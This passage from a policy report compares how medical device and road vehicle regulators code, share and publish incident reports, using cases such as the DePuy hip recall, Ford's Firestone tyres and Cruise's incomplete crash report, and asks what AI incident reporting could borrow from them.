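Medical device regulators receive too many reports to spend a year or more on each one, as air accident investigators can with a crash. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) alone receives more than two million reports a year of deaths, injuries and malfunctions that may involve a device, according to Healthcare Brew's *Recall Roundup* (2026). To find similar failures, regulators in different countries have agreed on a shared set of codes. They also send one another alerts about devices that worry them.

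Both arrangements come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group whose members include the regulators of the United States, the EU and China. Each member decides whether to adopt what the forum publishes, because the forum can't make law. Its work already covers some AI, because software that diagnoses disease or sets a drug dose is generally a medical device. The Portuguese hospital's agent only booked appointments at first, and it probably became a medical device when it took over medication.

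### Separate codes for the problem, the harm and the cause

A hospital or manufacturer describes the event in its own words and then adds codes from seven lists. A coding guide from IMDRF (2026) expects every report to contain at least one code from each:

- A: the problem with the device;
- G: the component involved;
- E: the patient's symptoms or condition;
- F: the consequences for the patient, such as delayed treatment;
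- B: the type of investigation;
- C: what the investigation found;
- D: the root cause, as the manufacturer sees it.

The A code should describe only what people observed, not a guess at the cause. If nobody knows the cause yet, the reporter enters D16, "Conclusion Not Yet Available", and the report still counts as complete. Later reports replace D16 with the cause, while the A code still describes the problem as it appeared at the time. With a similar form for AI incidents, the Portuguese hospital could file a usable report on the first day and leave the developer to find the cause.

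The codes are also hierarchical. A090803, a false negative result, falls under the broader A0908, an incorrect or imprecise result. If a Portuguese hospital uses the narrow code and a Canadian hospital uses the broad one, an analyst who searches for A0908 and all the codes under it will find both reports. The OECD's common format for AI incidents also aims to make reports comparable, but device regulators have far more experience doing this.

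### One AI failure in codes

The guide works through the case of an AI system that flags possible pneumonia on chest X-rays so doctors look at those patients first. The system missed pneumonia in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who got worse and needed intensive care.

| What happened | Code group | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| The software missed the pneumonia | A, device problem | A090803, false negative result |
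| The faulty part was software | G, component | G02008, computer software |
| The patient's pneumonia got worse | E, symptoms or condition | E0733, pneumonia |
| Diagnosis and treatment came late, and the patient deteriorated | F, health impact | F13, misdiagnosis; F04, delayed diagnosis; F05, delayed treatment; F30, disease progression; F07, worsening of an existing condition |
| The investigation used device data and information from the hospital | B, type of investigation | B24, review of event logs; B15, analysis of information from the user |
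| The software took patterns common in chronic lung disease for normal variation | C, findings | C1010, AI training or validation problem |
| The training data contained too few elderly patients with other illnesses | D, conclusion | D19, cause traced to AI training or validation |

Regulators in any country can now search for missed diagnoses that developers traced to training. But the code for this cause, D19, covers any failure in training or validation, so regulators can't tell from the code that elderly patients with lung disease are at risk. That information is only in the written account, which a foreign analyst may have to translate.

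The codes in the example also don't record that the fault appeared only in version 2.3 of the software, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions. Another hospital would want to know this, but a search for updates that made a product worse would miss the case.

Coders can also disagree about what belongs in a report. In the guide's example of a powered wheelchair that rolled into a junction, the brakes were overdue for maintenance, but the guide leaves this uncoded because it did not directly cause the accident. The same example lists a D code under the heading for C codes, a mistake that busy hospital staff could also make.

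When no code fits, the reporter chooses "Appropriate Term/Code Not Available" and can ask the forum for a new one. In the latest yearly revision, the forum received 380 requests for changes and accepted 128, according to IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026). Casus Consulting, which advises device companies, says requests are due by 1 September each year and the revision is usually published in early March. A new kind of AI failure that first appears in October 2026 might therefore not get its own code until March 2028. Until then, coders may file it with unrelated failures that also lack a code.

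### Who uses the codes

In September 2026, the United States, the EU, Japan and eight others rated themselves as having fully adopted the terminology, according to an IMDRF implementation report (2026). China, Russia and Argentina rated their adoption as partial, which can mean that a country leaves out some elements or covers fewer products. China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), had also rated its adoption as partial a year earlier in *Implementation of IMDRF document in China* (2025), without explaining what was missing.

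Some regulators have built the codes into their reporting systems. Casus Consulting notes that serious incident reports in Europe must include the device problem codes. Citeline's *Adverse Event Codes From IMDRF Now Used By FDA’s eMDR System* reported that the FDA's electronic system also accepts the forum's codes.

Regulators need more than shared codes to exchange whole records, so the forum has published a common data set, a standard list of fields for adverse event data. Only Brazil, Canada, the EU, Switzerland and the United States have fully adopted it. China, Russia and Argentina have not adopted it at all, although China has fully adopted the forum's definitions for devices that use machine learning.

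### Three laws and three sets of deadlines

Countries use the shared codes under quite different laws. In the EU, device law applies instead of Article 73 of the AI Act to most incidents involving AI in medical devices. The table gives the main deadlines for manufacturers, which generally run from when the company learns of the event.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
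| Death | 30 days | 10 days | 7 days |
| Serious injury | 30 days | 15 days, or 10 if the harm was unanticipated | 20 days |
| No serious harm, but the event could have caused it | 30 days | 15 days | 20 days |
| Most urgent cases | 5 working days, if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm | 2 days, for a serious public health threat | 12 hours, for a cluster of events |
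| Hospitals | Must report deaths and serious injuries within 10 working days, in some cases only to the manufacturer | EU law encourages reports; some countries require them | Must report deaths within 7 days and other serious events within 20 |
| Events abroad | Reportable if the company sells the same or a similar device in the US | Corrective action abroad is reportable if the device is also on the EU market and the reason is not purely local | Serious events abroad are reportable within 30 days |

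If the X-ray software had failed in the EU, China and the US on the same day, the EU would probably have received its report first, after 10 days. China's report would have been due after 20 days and the US report after 30. If the patient had died, China's report would have come first. These differences hardly matter when comparing the cases a year later, as long as all three reports use the code A090803.

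All three laws cover events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. If a radiologist catches the missed pneumonia in time, the manufacturer may still have to report the event. The EU's AI Act requires a report only when harm has actually occurred.

The last row matters most for learning across borders. A manufacturer that sells in several countries must tell the regulator in one country about some of the failures it discovers in another, so the regulator can learn about them even if the two governments don't communicate. This duty works because the manufacturer, unlike the developer of a downloadable AI model, usually knows where people use its product.

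Companies don't always meet the deadlines. In the *BMJ* in 2025, Everhart and colleagues found that about 71% of manufacturers' reports from late 2019 to 2022 reached the FDA within 30 days, while about 9% took more than six months.

### What the databases let outsiders see

The FDA publishes device reports in MAUDE, a database anyone can search. In March 2026, the agency launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace seven databases that together handled about six million reports a year on drugs, devices, food and other products. It planned to replace MAUDE in May. But in August, *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) was still based on MAUDE, and *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA's list of device news, shows no announcement of MAUDE's closure between early August and 25 November.

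The new system does not change what companies have to report, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), but it should make the reports easier to use. Outsiders could search device reports back to 1986, instead of only the last decade, and draw charts from them. Morgan Lewis warns its clients that plaintiffs' lawyers will search and chart the reports too, and that people may misread inaccurate or unverified reports. A Chilean regulator would also have to read the reports carefully, but it could look up an American X-ray product without asking permission.

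The EU has no public equivalent of MAUDE. National authorities publish manufacturers' safety notices, but generally not the incident reports behind them. EUDAMED, the EU's central device database, should eventually bring the reports together. Four of its six modules, including those for registering companies and devices, became compulsory on 28 May 2026. The module for incident reports, the most useful one for comparing failures, was not among them.

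China publishes yearly totals of adverse event reports for medical devices, and counted 396,345 in 2019, according to Cisema's *NMPA releases its 2019 Annual Report for Medical Device Adverse Event Monitoring* (2020). The FDA now receives at least five times as many, though the US has about a quarter of China's population. But these counts depend on how much devices are used and how readily people report problems, as well as on how dangerous the devices are.

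### Alerts before a recall

Regulators often suspect a device long before its manufacturer recalls it. The forum's exchange of National Competent Authority Reports (NCARs) exists for this period. Under IMDRF's *Medical Devices* (2025), which sets the rules, an authority can send a report for three reasons:

- a device has caused, or is highly likely to cause, an unanticipated serious threat to public health, even if nobody has yet been hurt;
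- national data show that a device fails significantly more often than similar devices, or more often than its manufacturer's records indicate, and the failures seriously threaten public health;
- the authority wants to share or request information about a serious threat that may affect other countries.

For example, an authority that sees more blood clots in patients with a certain heart pump can ask other authorities whether they have seen the same increase and know the cause. A single incident is not enough reason to ask unless it has clear implications for public health.

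Only regulators on the forum's management committee may join. The list of participants has 26 countries and the European Commission. It includes Portugal, the United States and China but not Chile, so a Portuguese alert about a hospital's AI agent would not reach Chile this way.

The authority that writes a report decides who may read it. A confidential report goes only to participants with which that authority has a confidentiality arrangement, and a non-confidential one goes to every participant. Neither kind is public, so hospitals see nothing unless the authority allows it. Recipients also need the authority's permission before they contact the manufacturer. This protects an unfinished investigation, but it could delay a regulator that wants to know whether its own hospitals are running the faulty version.

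Participants send reports by email, with no general deadline. A secretariat checks the numbering and attachments but does not assess the risk, so each receiving country has to do so itself. Roche (2016), in *National Competent Authority Report Exchange Programme*, counted 26 reports in the first year, eight of which did not meet the exchange's own criteria. Of the valid reports, 56% were confidential, so a participant without any confidentiality arrangements would have seen fewer than half. Those figures are ten years old, but the exchange was clearly designed to share a few serious warnings rather than to pool every report.

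Brennan (2019) reported in *China Joins IMDRF's Safety Information Exchange Program* that China joined in 2019, when participants were already asking for more bilateral confidentiality arrangements. China receives all non-confidential reports, but it receives confidential ones only from authorities with which it has such an arrangement. It can also send reports without adopting the common data set, which is an optional attachment. If Chinese regulators noticed a trend in failures of the X-ray software, they could therefore already warn regulators in Lisbon and Washington without a new agreement on AI.

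### The DePuy hip implant

One of the exchange's examples of a worrying trend is an unusually high number of repeat operations on metal-on-metal hip implants, as revealed by a national registry. In a well-known case of this kind, almost three years passed between one country's data and a worldwide recall.

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling its ASR hip implant outside the United States in 2003. The implant came in two versions, one that capped the top of the thigh bone and one that replaced the whole joint. DePuy sold only the second in the United States, starting in 2005.

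- In September 2007, Australia's joint replacement registry reported that surgeons were having to replace ASR implants more often than expected.
- In August 2009, the FDA refused to approve the capping version. *The New York Times* revealed this in 2012; the letter to the company had been confidential.
- In December 2009, DePuy withdrew the ASR in Australia and gave commercial reasons.
- In August 2010, DePuy recalled the implant worldwide, after data from England and Wales showed that 12% to 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years.

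By then, about 93,000 people worldwide had received an ASR implant. The recall came 35 months after the Australian signal and eight months after the Australian withdrawal.

Secrecy may have caused some delay, because surgeons in other countries did not know about the FDA's refusal. But the Australian registry published its findings, so foreign regulators and surgeons could have read them in 2007. They did not agree on what the findings meant. DePuy argued that surgeons' technique explained many of the failures, and the question was hard to settle with early figures from one fairly small country. The United States had no national hip registry to check those figures against.

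The registry revealed the problem because it recorded how many people had received each implant and how many had needed another operation. Complaints, however well coded, would not have shown how many people had the implant. A comparable registry for the X-ray software would record which version analyzed each patient's scan and whether the patient turned out to have pneumonia.

### What reports on AI devices leave out

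In a 2023 study of how AI devices fail, Lyell and colleagues examined 266 MAUDE reports on devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and October 2021. About 16% described actual harm, and 66% described a hazard that could have caused harm. Problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, contributed to 82% of the events, so regulators who looked only for faulty algorithms would miss most of them. Mistakes in how people used the devices made up only 7% of the events, but they were about four times as likely as other problems to harm someone.

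In a broader study published in 2025, Babic, Cohen and colleagues linked 943 reports to more than 800 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. That averages little more than one report per device over as long as 14 years, but a handful of products accounted for the great majority of the reports, and most devices had none. This could mean that most AI devices are very safe, that few hospitals use them or that nobody recognises their failures. The reports don't show which explanation is right, and many had blank fields.

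Babic and colleagues also describe failures that are hard to report on the American forms. Suppose a hospital installs the X-ray software when most of its patients are under 60, and a retirement community then opens nearby. The software works as it did before, but it misses more cases because more of the scans now come from older patients, for whom it was badly trained. No part has broken, and no single scan shows the change. A form for reporting what went wrong with the device on a particular day can record only one missed diagnosis at a time.

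The forum's AI codes help with part of this problem, because C1010 and D19 let a manufacturer name poor training data as the cause. But someone has to suspect the training data first, and that usually takes a pattern of cases. Errors by generative AI will be even harder to code, because a plausible but wrong paragraph in a patient's notes is not simply a false positive or a false negative. The FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI in August 2026 and asked for comments.

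### What the codes could not fix

Common codes let a Canadian and a Portuguese official search for the same kind of failure under different laws and in different languages, an ability AI regulators still lack. It is harder to show that this has made patients safer. The forum's own guide says only that widespread use "is expected to improve signal detection".

The codes can't recover events that nobody reports. In 1986, the US government's audit office found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. That figure predates today's rules and may be much too low now, but mistakes in AI diagnosis can be particularly hard to notice. A patient with a failing hip implant is in pain and goes back to the surgeon, whereas when software misses pneumonia on an X-ray, the doctor may think the disease developed later, and no one connects it with the X-ray.

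Regulators also cannot calculate incident rates from coded reports alone, because they need to know how much each product is used. Suppose they hold 40 reports of missed pneumonia for one product and 10 for another. A table of coded reports would make the first look worse. But if the first has read two million scans and the second 100,000, the second has five times as many reports per scan. As in aviation, differences in readiness to report could still distort the per-scan comparison.

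AI developers are in a better position than hip manufacturers to track how much their products are used. A company that runs its model as an online service can count how many scans each version processes, so it could include that number in every incident report. Regulators would still have to ask hospitals for the scan counts of downloaded models, and for the number of missed diagnoses that only a later examination can reveal.

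## Road vehicles: reporting failures that happen abroad

A company that sells cars in the United States must tell the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), when it recalls a similar car in another country. Congress created this duty in 2000, after Ford replaced dangerous tyres abroad without telling NHTSA.

### The Ford and Firestone tyres

In August 1999, Ford began replacing Firestone tyres on its sport utility vehicles in the Persian Gulf region. The tread could separate and make the driver lose control. Ford did the same in Thailand and Venezuela in the first half of 2000. It told owners that the cause was driving habits and conditions "unique to each geographical region". According to NHTSA's *Reporting of Information About Foreign Safety Recalls and Campaigns* (2002), Ford later explained that it did not immediately inform the agency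 because no regulation required it to.

The same tyres were failing in hot American states. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2000, and Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres that August. The agency eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths in the United States.

If Ford had been required to report the Gulf replacements, NHTSA would have heard about them about eight months before it opened its investigation. The agency might still have done nothing, since no investigation followed when an insurance analyst sent it a list of 21 tread failures in 1998. But a manufacturer's decision to pay for replacement tyres is much stronger evidence than a list of insurance claims.

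### What a manufacturer must report

The Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act became law on 1 November 2000. It gives a manufacturer five working days to report to NHTSA in two situations:

- it decides to conduct a safety recall or other safety campaign in a foreign country;
- a foreign government notifies it that it must conduct one.

Both apply only if the vehicle or equipment is identical or "substantially similar" to something on sale in the United States. In the text published by FindLaw (2025), which days count as working days depends on the business practices of both the office that makes the decision and the office that reports it.

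NHTSA defined a campaign broadly enough to include a message to owners or dealers about safe operation, repair or replacement, even if the manufacturer admits no defect. Carmakers wanted to limit the reporting duty to actions that would count as recalls in the United States. NHTSA refused because companies often run safety campaigns without acknowledging that anything is wrong. An order from a regional government, such as a Canadian province, also counts.

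The similarity test was harder to write. NHTSA first proposed that two vehicles would be similar if they shared the faulty part. Volkswagen replied that a car has more than 10,000 components, and a trade association knew of no company that tracked them all. NHTSA dropped the idea. Under the final rule, a foreign vehicle is similar if it meets any of these tests:

- it has been on sale in Canada or meets Canadian safety standards;
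- NHTSA has already found it similar enough for private import;
- a factory in the United States built it for export;
- it uses the same platform, meaning the basic structure under the body, as a vehicle on sale in the United States.

Equipment has its own test, which does take shared components into account. Tyres are similar if their size, ratings and construction match, regardless of factory or brand line.

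### Where the duty falls short

The platform test can miss a shared part. Around the time of the rule, Ford was replacing faulty brake parts on pickup trucks in Thailand, Malaysia and Fiji. Ford told NHTSA that it did not sell the model in the United States. NHTSA pointed out that this left open whether American cars used the same brake parts. If they did but were built on a different platform, the final rule would not require a report on the trucks.

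Manufacturers also report only their own campaigns. If a Japanese company recalls cars because of a faulty switch, an American company that buys the same switch does not have to report the Japanese recall. The switch maker must report only if it runs its own campaign and sells the switch for use in the United States.

A more serious weakness is that the reporting deadline runs from a company's decision to act. A company that knows about deaths abroad and does nothing has no campaign to report, although another part of the TREAD Act requires it to report certain deaths and injuries abroad. NHTSA also chose not to require a report when a company tells dealers to stop selling a model. A company could therefore halt sales in Thailand over a suspected fault and tell NHTSA only once it decided to warn owners or repair their cars.

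The law only brings information into the United States, so other countries need their own versions. China's recall regulation, in force since 2013, requires carmakers to file information on recalls they conduct outside China.

### A similar duty for one AI model

Suppose Chile copied the TREAD Act for AI. A Californian developer sells the same agent in Portugal and Chile. On Monday 1 March 2027, it tells Portuguese hospitals to stop the agent from changing medication schedules, because the agent has given a patient a double dose. The developer would have to tell the Chilean regulator by Monday 8 March.

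As with medical devices, the company would provide the information, so Chile would not need a treaty or confidentiality arrangement with Portugal. The duty would also help a country with no AI incident reporting system, as long as someone in its government reads the reports.

Copying the American trigger would work badly, though. Carmakers have traditionally had to write to owners before a repair, whereas an AI company can change a hosted model in an afternoon without telling anyone. The duty should therefore cover any change made in response to a safety failure, including a new filter, a withdrawn permission or a return to an earlier version. A report would be useful even if the developer fixed every customer's copy at once, because Chilean hospitals would still need to check what the agent did before the repair, and rival developers might have the same fault.

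For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of a vehicle platform is the base model. If a Chilean pharmacy's agent and a Portuguese hospital's agent use the same base model, a failure at the hospital should be reportable in Chile. A test based on shared components could also cover shared safety filters and tools. Volkswagen's objection has less force here, because a developer that runs its model as a service can see which customers use which version and tools. It cannot see this for downloaded copies, but it knows that it offered the model for download.

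Chile might then receive thousands of reports about faults that affect only one product. The American rule for child seats handles this sensibly. The manufacturer must report, but it may add its reasons for thinking that the local product is safe. The regulator can then check claims like the one Ford made about the Gulf.

The rule that companies report only their own campaigns would do more harm in AI than in road vehicles. A company in Hangzhou that downloads a model, retrains it and later withdraws it would not have to report the withdrawal in Chile unless it also sold there. The original developer might never hear of it.

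### Crash reports for automated driving in the United States

Recalls come late, so NHTSA also collects reports of individual crashes that involve automation. Its order distinguishes two kinds of system. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task, at least under some conditions. A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must supervise it constantly.

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A named company must report a crash on an American public road within five calendar days if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash had one of these results:

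- a death;
- a trip to hospital for treatment;
- a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an air bag deployment;
- a vehicle towed away, if the car had an automated driving system.

Reports of less serious crashes involving automated driving systems are due by the 15th of the following month. These include crashes with damage above $1,000, and crashes with less damage if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Minor crashes of Level 2 cars do not have to be reported.

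The reporting period begins when the company receives notice from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be penalized up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Earlier versions of the order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. The 2025 version also ended most duplicate reports on the same crash and the monthly reports from companies that had no crashes. In 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to renew its approval of the data collection for three years. The order itself lasts until April 2028.

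NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold the three items an engineer in another country would probably want most: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and parts of the written account.

The order applies to a list of companies that includes American subsidiaries of the Chinese firms Baidu and DiDi. They must report their crashes in California to NHTSA, but not their crashes in Beijing.

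### European and UN rules

In the EU, vehicle law governs reporting on automated cars because Article 73 of the AI Act does not apply to them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events to the authorities without delay. Manufacturers have a month to report other events that require a remedy, and must also submit a yearly report.

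On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are in two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States and China.

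Neither text binds every country yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027. Countries in the second group are expected to start putting the global regulation into national law. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

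In comments to NHTSA, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) described three layers of reporting in the draft global regulation. Manufacturers would give timely notice of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and report periodically on wider trends. These reports would be more useful to engineers than a list of crashes, because the periodic ones could reveal a problem that no single crash shows.

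The car industry supported adoption but objected to parts of the draft. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) complained that an injury would count if it needed "medical attention", which might include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. It also said that a car might be towed only because a minor knock had broken a sensor. The group asked for the American thresholds instead. It feared, too, that plaintiffs' lawyers would obtain the reports and safety analyses, a risk that it said does not exist in most other countries.

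The complaint about thresholds has some merit, but adopting the American ones would not resolve it, because they changed in 2025 and could change again in 2028. If every country used the same definition and recorded the severity of each event, analysts could then exclude the pharmacy cases.

### China after the Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025, three university students died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on a motorway in Anhui province. Xiaomi said the car was travelling at 116 km/h with assisted driving on when the system detected an obstacle and warned the driver, who took over seconds before the impact.

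In the United States, the version of NHTSA's order then in force would have required a report of the crash within one day, and the current version would require one within five days. The driver's last-second action would have made no difference, because the order covers any use of the system in the 30 seconds before a crash.

In April, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what driver assistance could do and to stop testing unfinished software on customers. In August, the ministry and the market regulator proposed closer supervision of recalls, online software updates and advertising. In September, Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 cars to update software that might not recognise or handle some extreme situations on motorways.

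The recall came almost six months after the deaths. If Xiaomi had sold a similar car in the United States, its deadline for reporting the foreign recall would have been counted only from the decision to recall. Xiaomi did not sell cars there, so it had no duty to report, even though other companies' cars also have to hand control back to drivers at roadworks.

In China, companies that test automated cars on public roads must report a death, serious injury or wrecked vehicle to local authorities within 24 hours. Separate rules cover cars on sale, whose manufacturers must investigate a possible defect immediately and report the result. China is also writing a national rule for automated driving. In January 2026, its representative told the UN working group that this rule was based on the global draft and added more detail, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

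The table compares the main rules. The UN column describes the draft on which Consumer Reports and the Alliance commented.

| | United States | European Union | UN global regulation | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Automated and Level 2 | Fully automated | Automated | Test vehicles, and cars on sale |
| Threshold | Death, hospital, vulnerable road user or air bag; also tow-away or property damage for automated cars | Safety-critical events | Critical and significant occurrences, including some injuries and tow-aways | Tests: death, serious injury or wrecked vehicle; cars on sale: possible defect |
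| First report | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month for lesser crashes | Without delay | Timely notice | Tests: 24 hours; cars on sale: after an immediate investigation |
| Later reports | Monthly, if important facts change | One month for events that need a remedy; yearly report | Short-term and periodic | Tests: written analysis within 5 working days of the official finding on responsibility |
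| Publication | Individual reports, with up to three items withheld | No public database of reports | Left to each country | Recalls, but generally not crash reports |

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car struck her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about six metres.

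Cruise's first report to NHTSA and the update it filed ten days after the crash described the collision but left out that the car then dragged the pedestrian. A regulator who read them would have blamed the human driver and seen little to correct in the automated car. Other companies needed to know that the automated car had failed by moving after the collision.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise replied it had shown officials the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. The firm found no intent to deceive but blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators.

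The consequences were:

- California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023;
- the state's Public Utilities Commission imposed a penalty of $112,500;
- NHTSA imposed a penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024;
- in November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000.

The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that had cost General Motors billions. Losing its permits hurt the company far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

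The standard form is also poorly suited to a case like this. It has a field for the car's movement before the crash, but the dragging happened afterwards, so it would appear mainly in the written account, which is one of the three items a company can ask NHTSA to withhold. Since 2025, a manufacturer and an operator no longer both have to report a crash unless they have different information. This avoids double counting but removes a second account that might show what the first left out.

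Once the facts were public, they were useful elsewhere. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the draft UN regulation would require an automated car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move.

### Two fleets with the same failure rate

Even when reports are complete, counting them alone can be misleading. Suppose two fleets in different countries use the same driving system, and each has ten crashes per million miles. In each fleet, 10% of crashes send somebody to hospital, another 30% cause more than $1,000 of damage, and the remaining 60% are minor.

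| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 20 million | 4 million |
| All crashes | 200 | 40 |
| Reporting threshold | Hospital treatment or damage above $1,000 | Hospital treatment only |
| Reported crashes | 80 | 4 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 4 | 1 |
| Hospital crashes per million miles | 1 | 1 |

Fleet A appears to be 20 times as dangerous as the other fleet. Dividing by mileage removes a factor of five, but fleet A still looks four times as dangerous because its country also counts crashes that damage only property. The difference disappears only when an analyst compares the same kind of crash in both fleets, which requires each report to record how serious the crash was.

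Chance also matters when there are only four crashes. Fleet B could easily have had two or seven that year with the same system, so a regulator should not draw conclusions from one year's figure.

Total mileage is not enough to compare fleets that drive in different places, because a million miles on an empty motorway bring fewer encounters with cyclists than a million in central Lisbon. A fair comparison needs the miles driven with the system on, broken down by road type, speed, light, weather and software version. Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to require reporting of mileage with the system on, and wanted reports to state whether the system had failed, asked a human to take over or received remote help.

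For the hospital's agent, the equivalent of mileage would be the number of medication changes it made with each model version and set of permissions. The number of hospitals that bought it would be a much worse measure of use, because one hospital may use it twice a day and another 2,000 times.

### What analysts have made of the American data

NHTSA's first summary, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes of Level 2 cars over about ten months. Tesla had 273 of them and Honda 90. These figures don't show that Teslas were more dangerous, because NHTSA did not know how far each company's customers had driven with the system on. Better monitoring can also raise a company's count. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, whereas other carmakers may hear of a crash only if a customer complains.

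Researchers at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, knew how far their own fleet had driven. Over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, they found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than they would expect from human drivers on comparable roads. This is much better evidence than a raw crash count. However, the researchers worked for the company, serious crashes were few, and the estimate for human drivers depended on police records and on adjustments for where Waymo drives. The result also can't be applied to another company's cars or to a city with different traffic.

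In a 2024 study, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding worked around the lack of mileage data by comparing crashes with other crashes. They matched about 2,100 crashes involving automated or assisted driving with about 35,000 involving human drivers. The automated group had lower odds of an accident in most situations, but about five times the odds at dawn or dusk and twice the odds in turns. Engineers can use a study like this to decide where to look for a fault, but not to calculate the number of crashes per mile. The study also combined driverless cars with cars that a human must supervise.

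NHTSA acknowledges on its data page that some published totals exceed the number of crashes, because several sources or companies reported the same crash with different details. The 2025 changes should reduce this duplication, but they also make years harder to compare. Since June 2025, a tow-away alone no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable, so the count could fall even if the cars crash as often as before. To compare 2024 with 2026, an analyst must first remove the older crashes that the new order would not cover.

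## Pooling AI incident records from public and official sources

No organisation combines the official AI incident reports of Europe, the United States and China. Anyone looking for the same failure in several countries has to begin with two public collections that rely mainly on news stories, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

### Two collections of news stories

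The AI Incident Database is a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit an article, a court filing or a research paper, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. The database's editorial guide defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. An allegation is enough, because the editors don't check every factual claim. They give each incident a numbered record and add later reports about it to that record.

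Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors sent in 84% of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most of them send in articles they happen to come across. The database held 1,460 incidents at the time. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new records from May to July 2026, and incident numbers have since reached at least 1677.

Incident 1677 in the AI Incident Database concerns gas turbines that xAI reportedly ran without a permit to power a data centre in Mississippi. The pollution may well have harmed people, but no AI system misbehaved. An engineer looking for faults in models would have to filter the case out.

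The OECD's monitor uses software where the database uses volunteers and editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily routine:

1. Event Registry, a news analysis service, processes more than 150,000 articles and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups that concern AI.
2. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither.
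3. The models label each article separately, and the most common label becomes the label of the whole event.
4. Another model uses three articles from leading outlets to fill in the summary, type of harm, severity and country.
5. Software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

Around the middle of 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's list, or 14,530 entries in total. By early December, the list had about 19,565. The OECD's description gives two growth rates, about 10 and about 30 entries a day, and the higher rate fits these totals better.

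The monitor has almost twelve times as many entries as the database. This difference is weak evidence about how often AI fails, because the monitor includes hazards and collects its articles automatically.

### What the collections miss and what they count twice

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an incident and a public database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI contributed to it, keep a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident.

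The losses multiply from one filter to the next. Suppose two countries have the same number of incidents, but 70% get through each of the six filters in the first country and 50% in the second. About 12% of the first country's incidents would reach the database, compared with less than 2% of the second's, so the second country would look more than seven times as safe.

Incident records are very likely to include a shocking reply from an American chatbot that spreads on social media. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone noticing the pattern.

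Companies' reports to the CAC are not public, which makes Chinese incidents even harder to collect. The AI Incident Database's contributors cover some foreign-language news using translation software. The OECD ranks news outlets within their own countries, which gives local media a better chance of being included, but it can use only what Event Registry collects. Nobody seems to have measured how many Chinese incidents are missing.

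An entry that mentions China may also have nothing to do with a Chinese failure. For example, the OECD monitor labelled an article about export controls on Nvidia chips as a hazard. The machine-written explanation was that the chips are AI systems and could be misused.

Duplicates are a particular problem for the monitor. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably appear as separate events. The Hugging Face break-in made the news in several waves between mid-July and late August 2026, and each wave could have produced a new entry.

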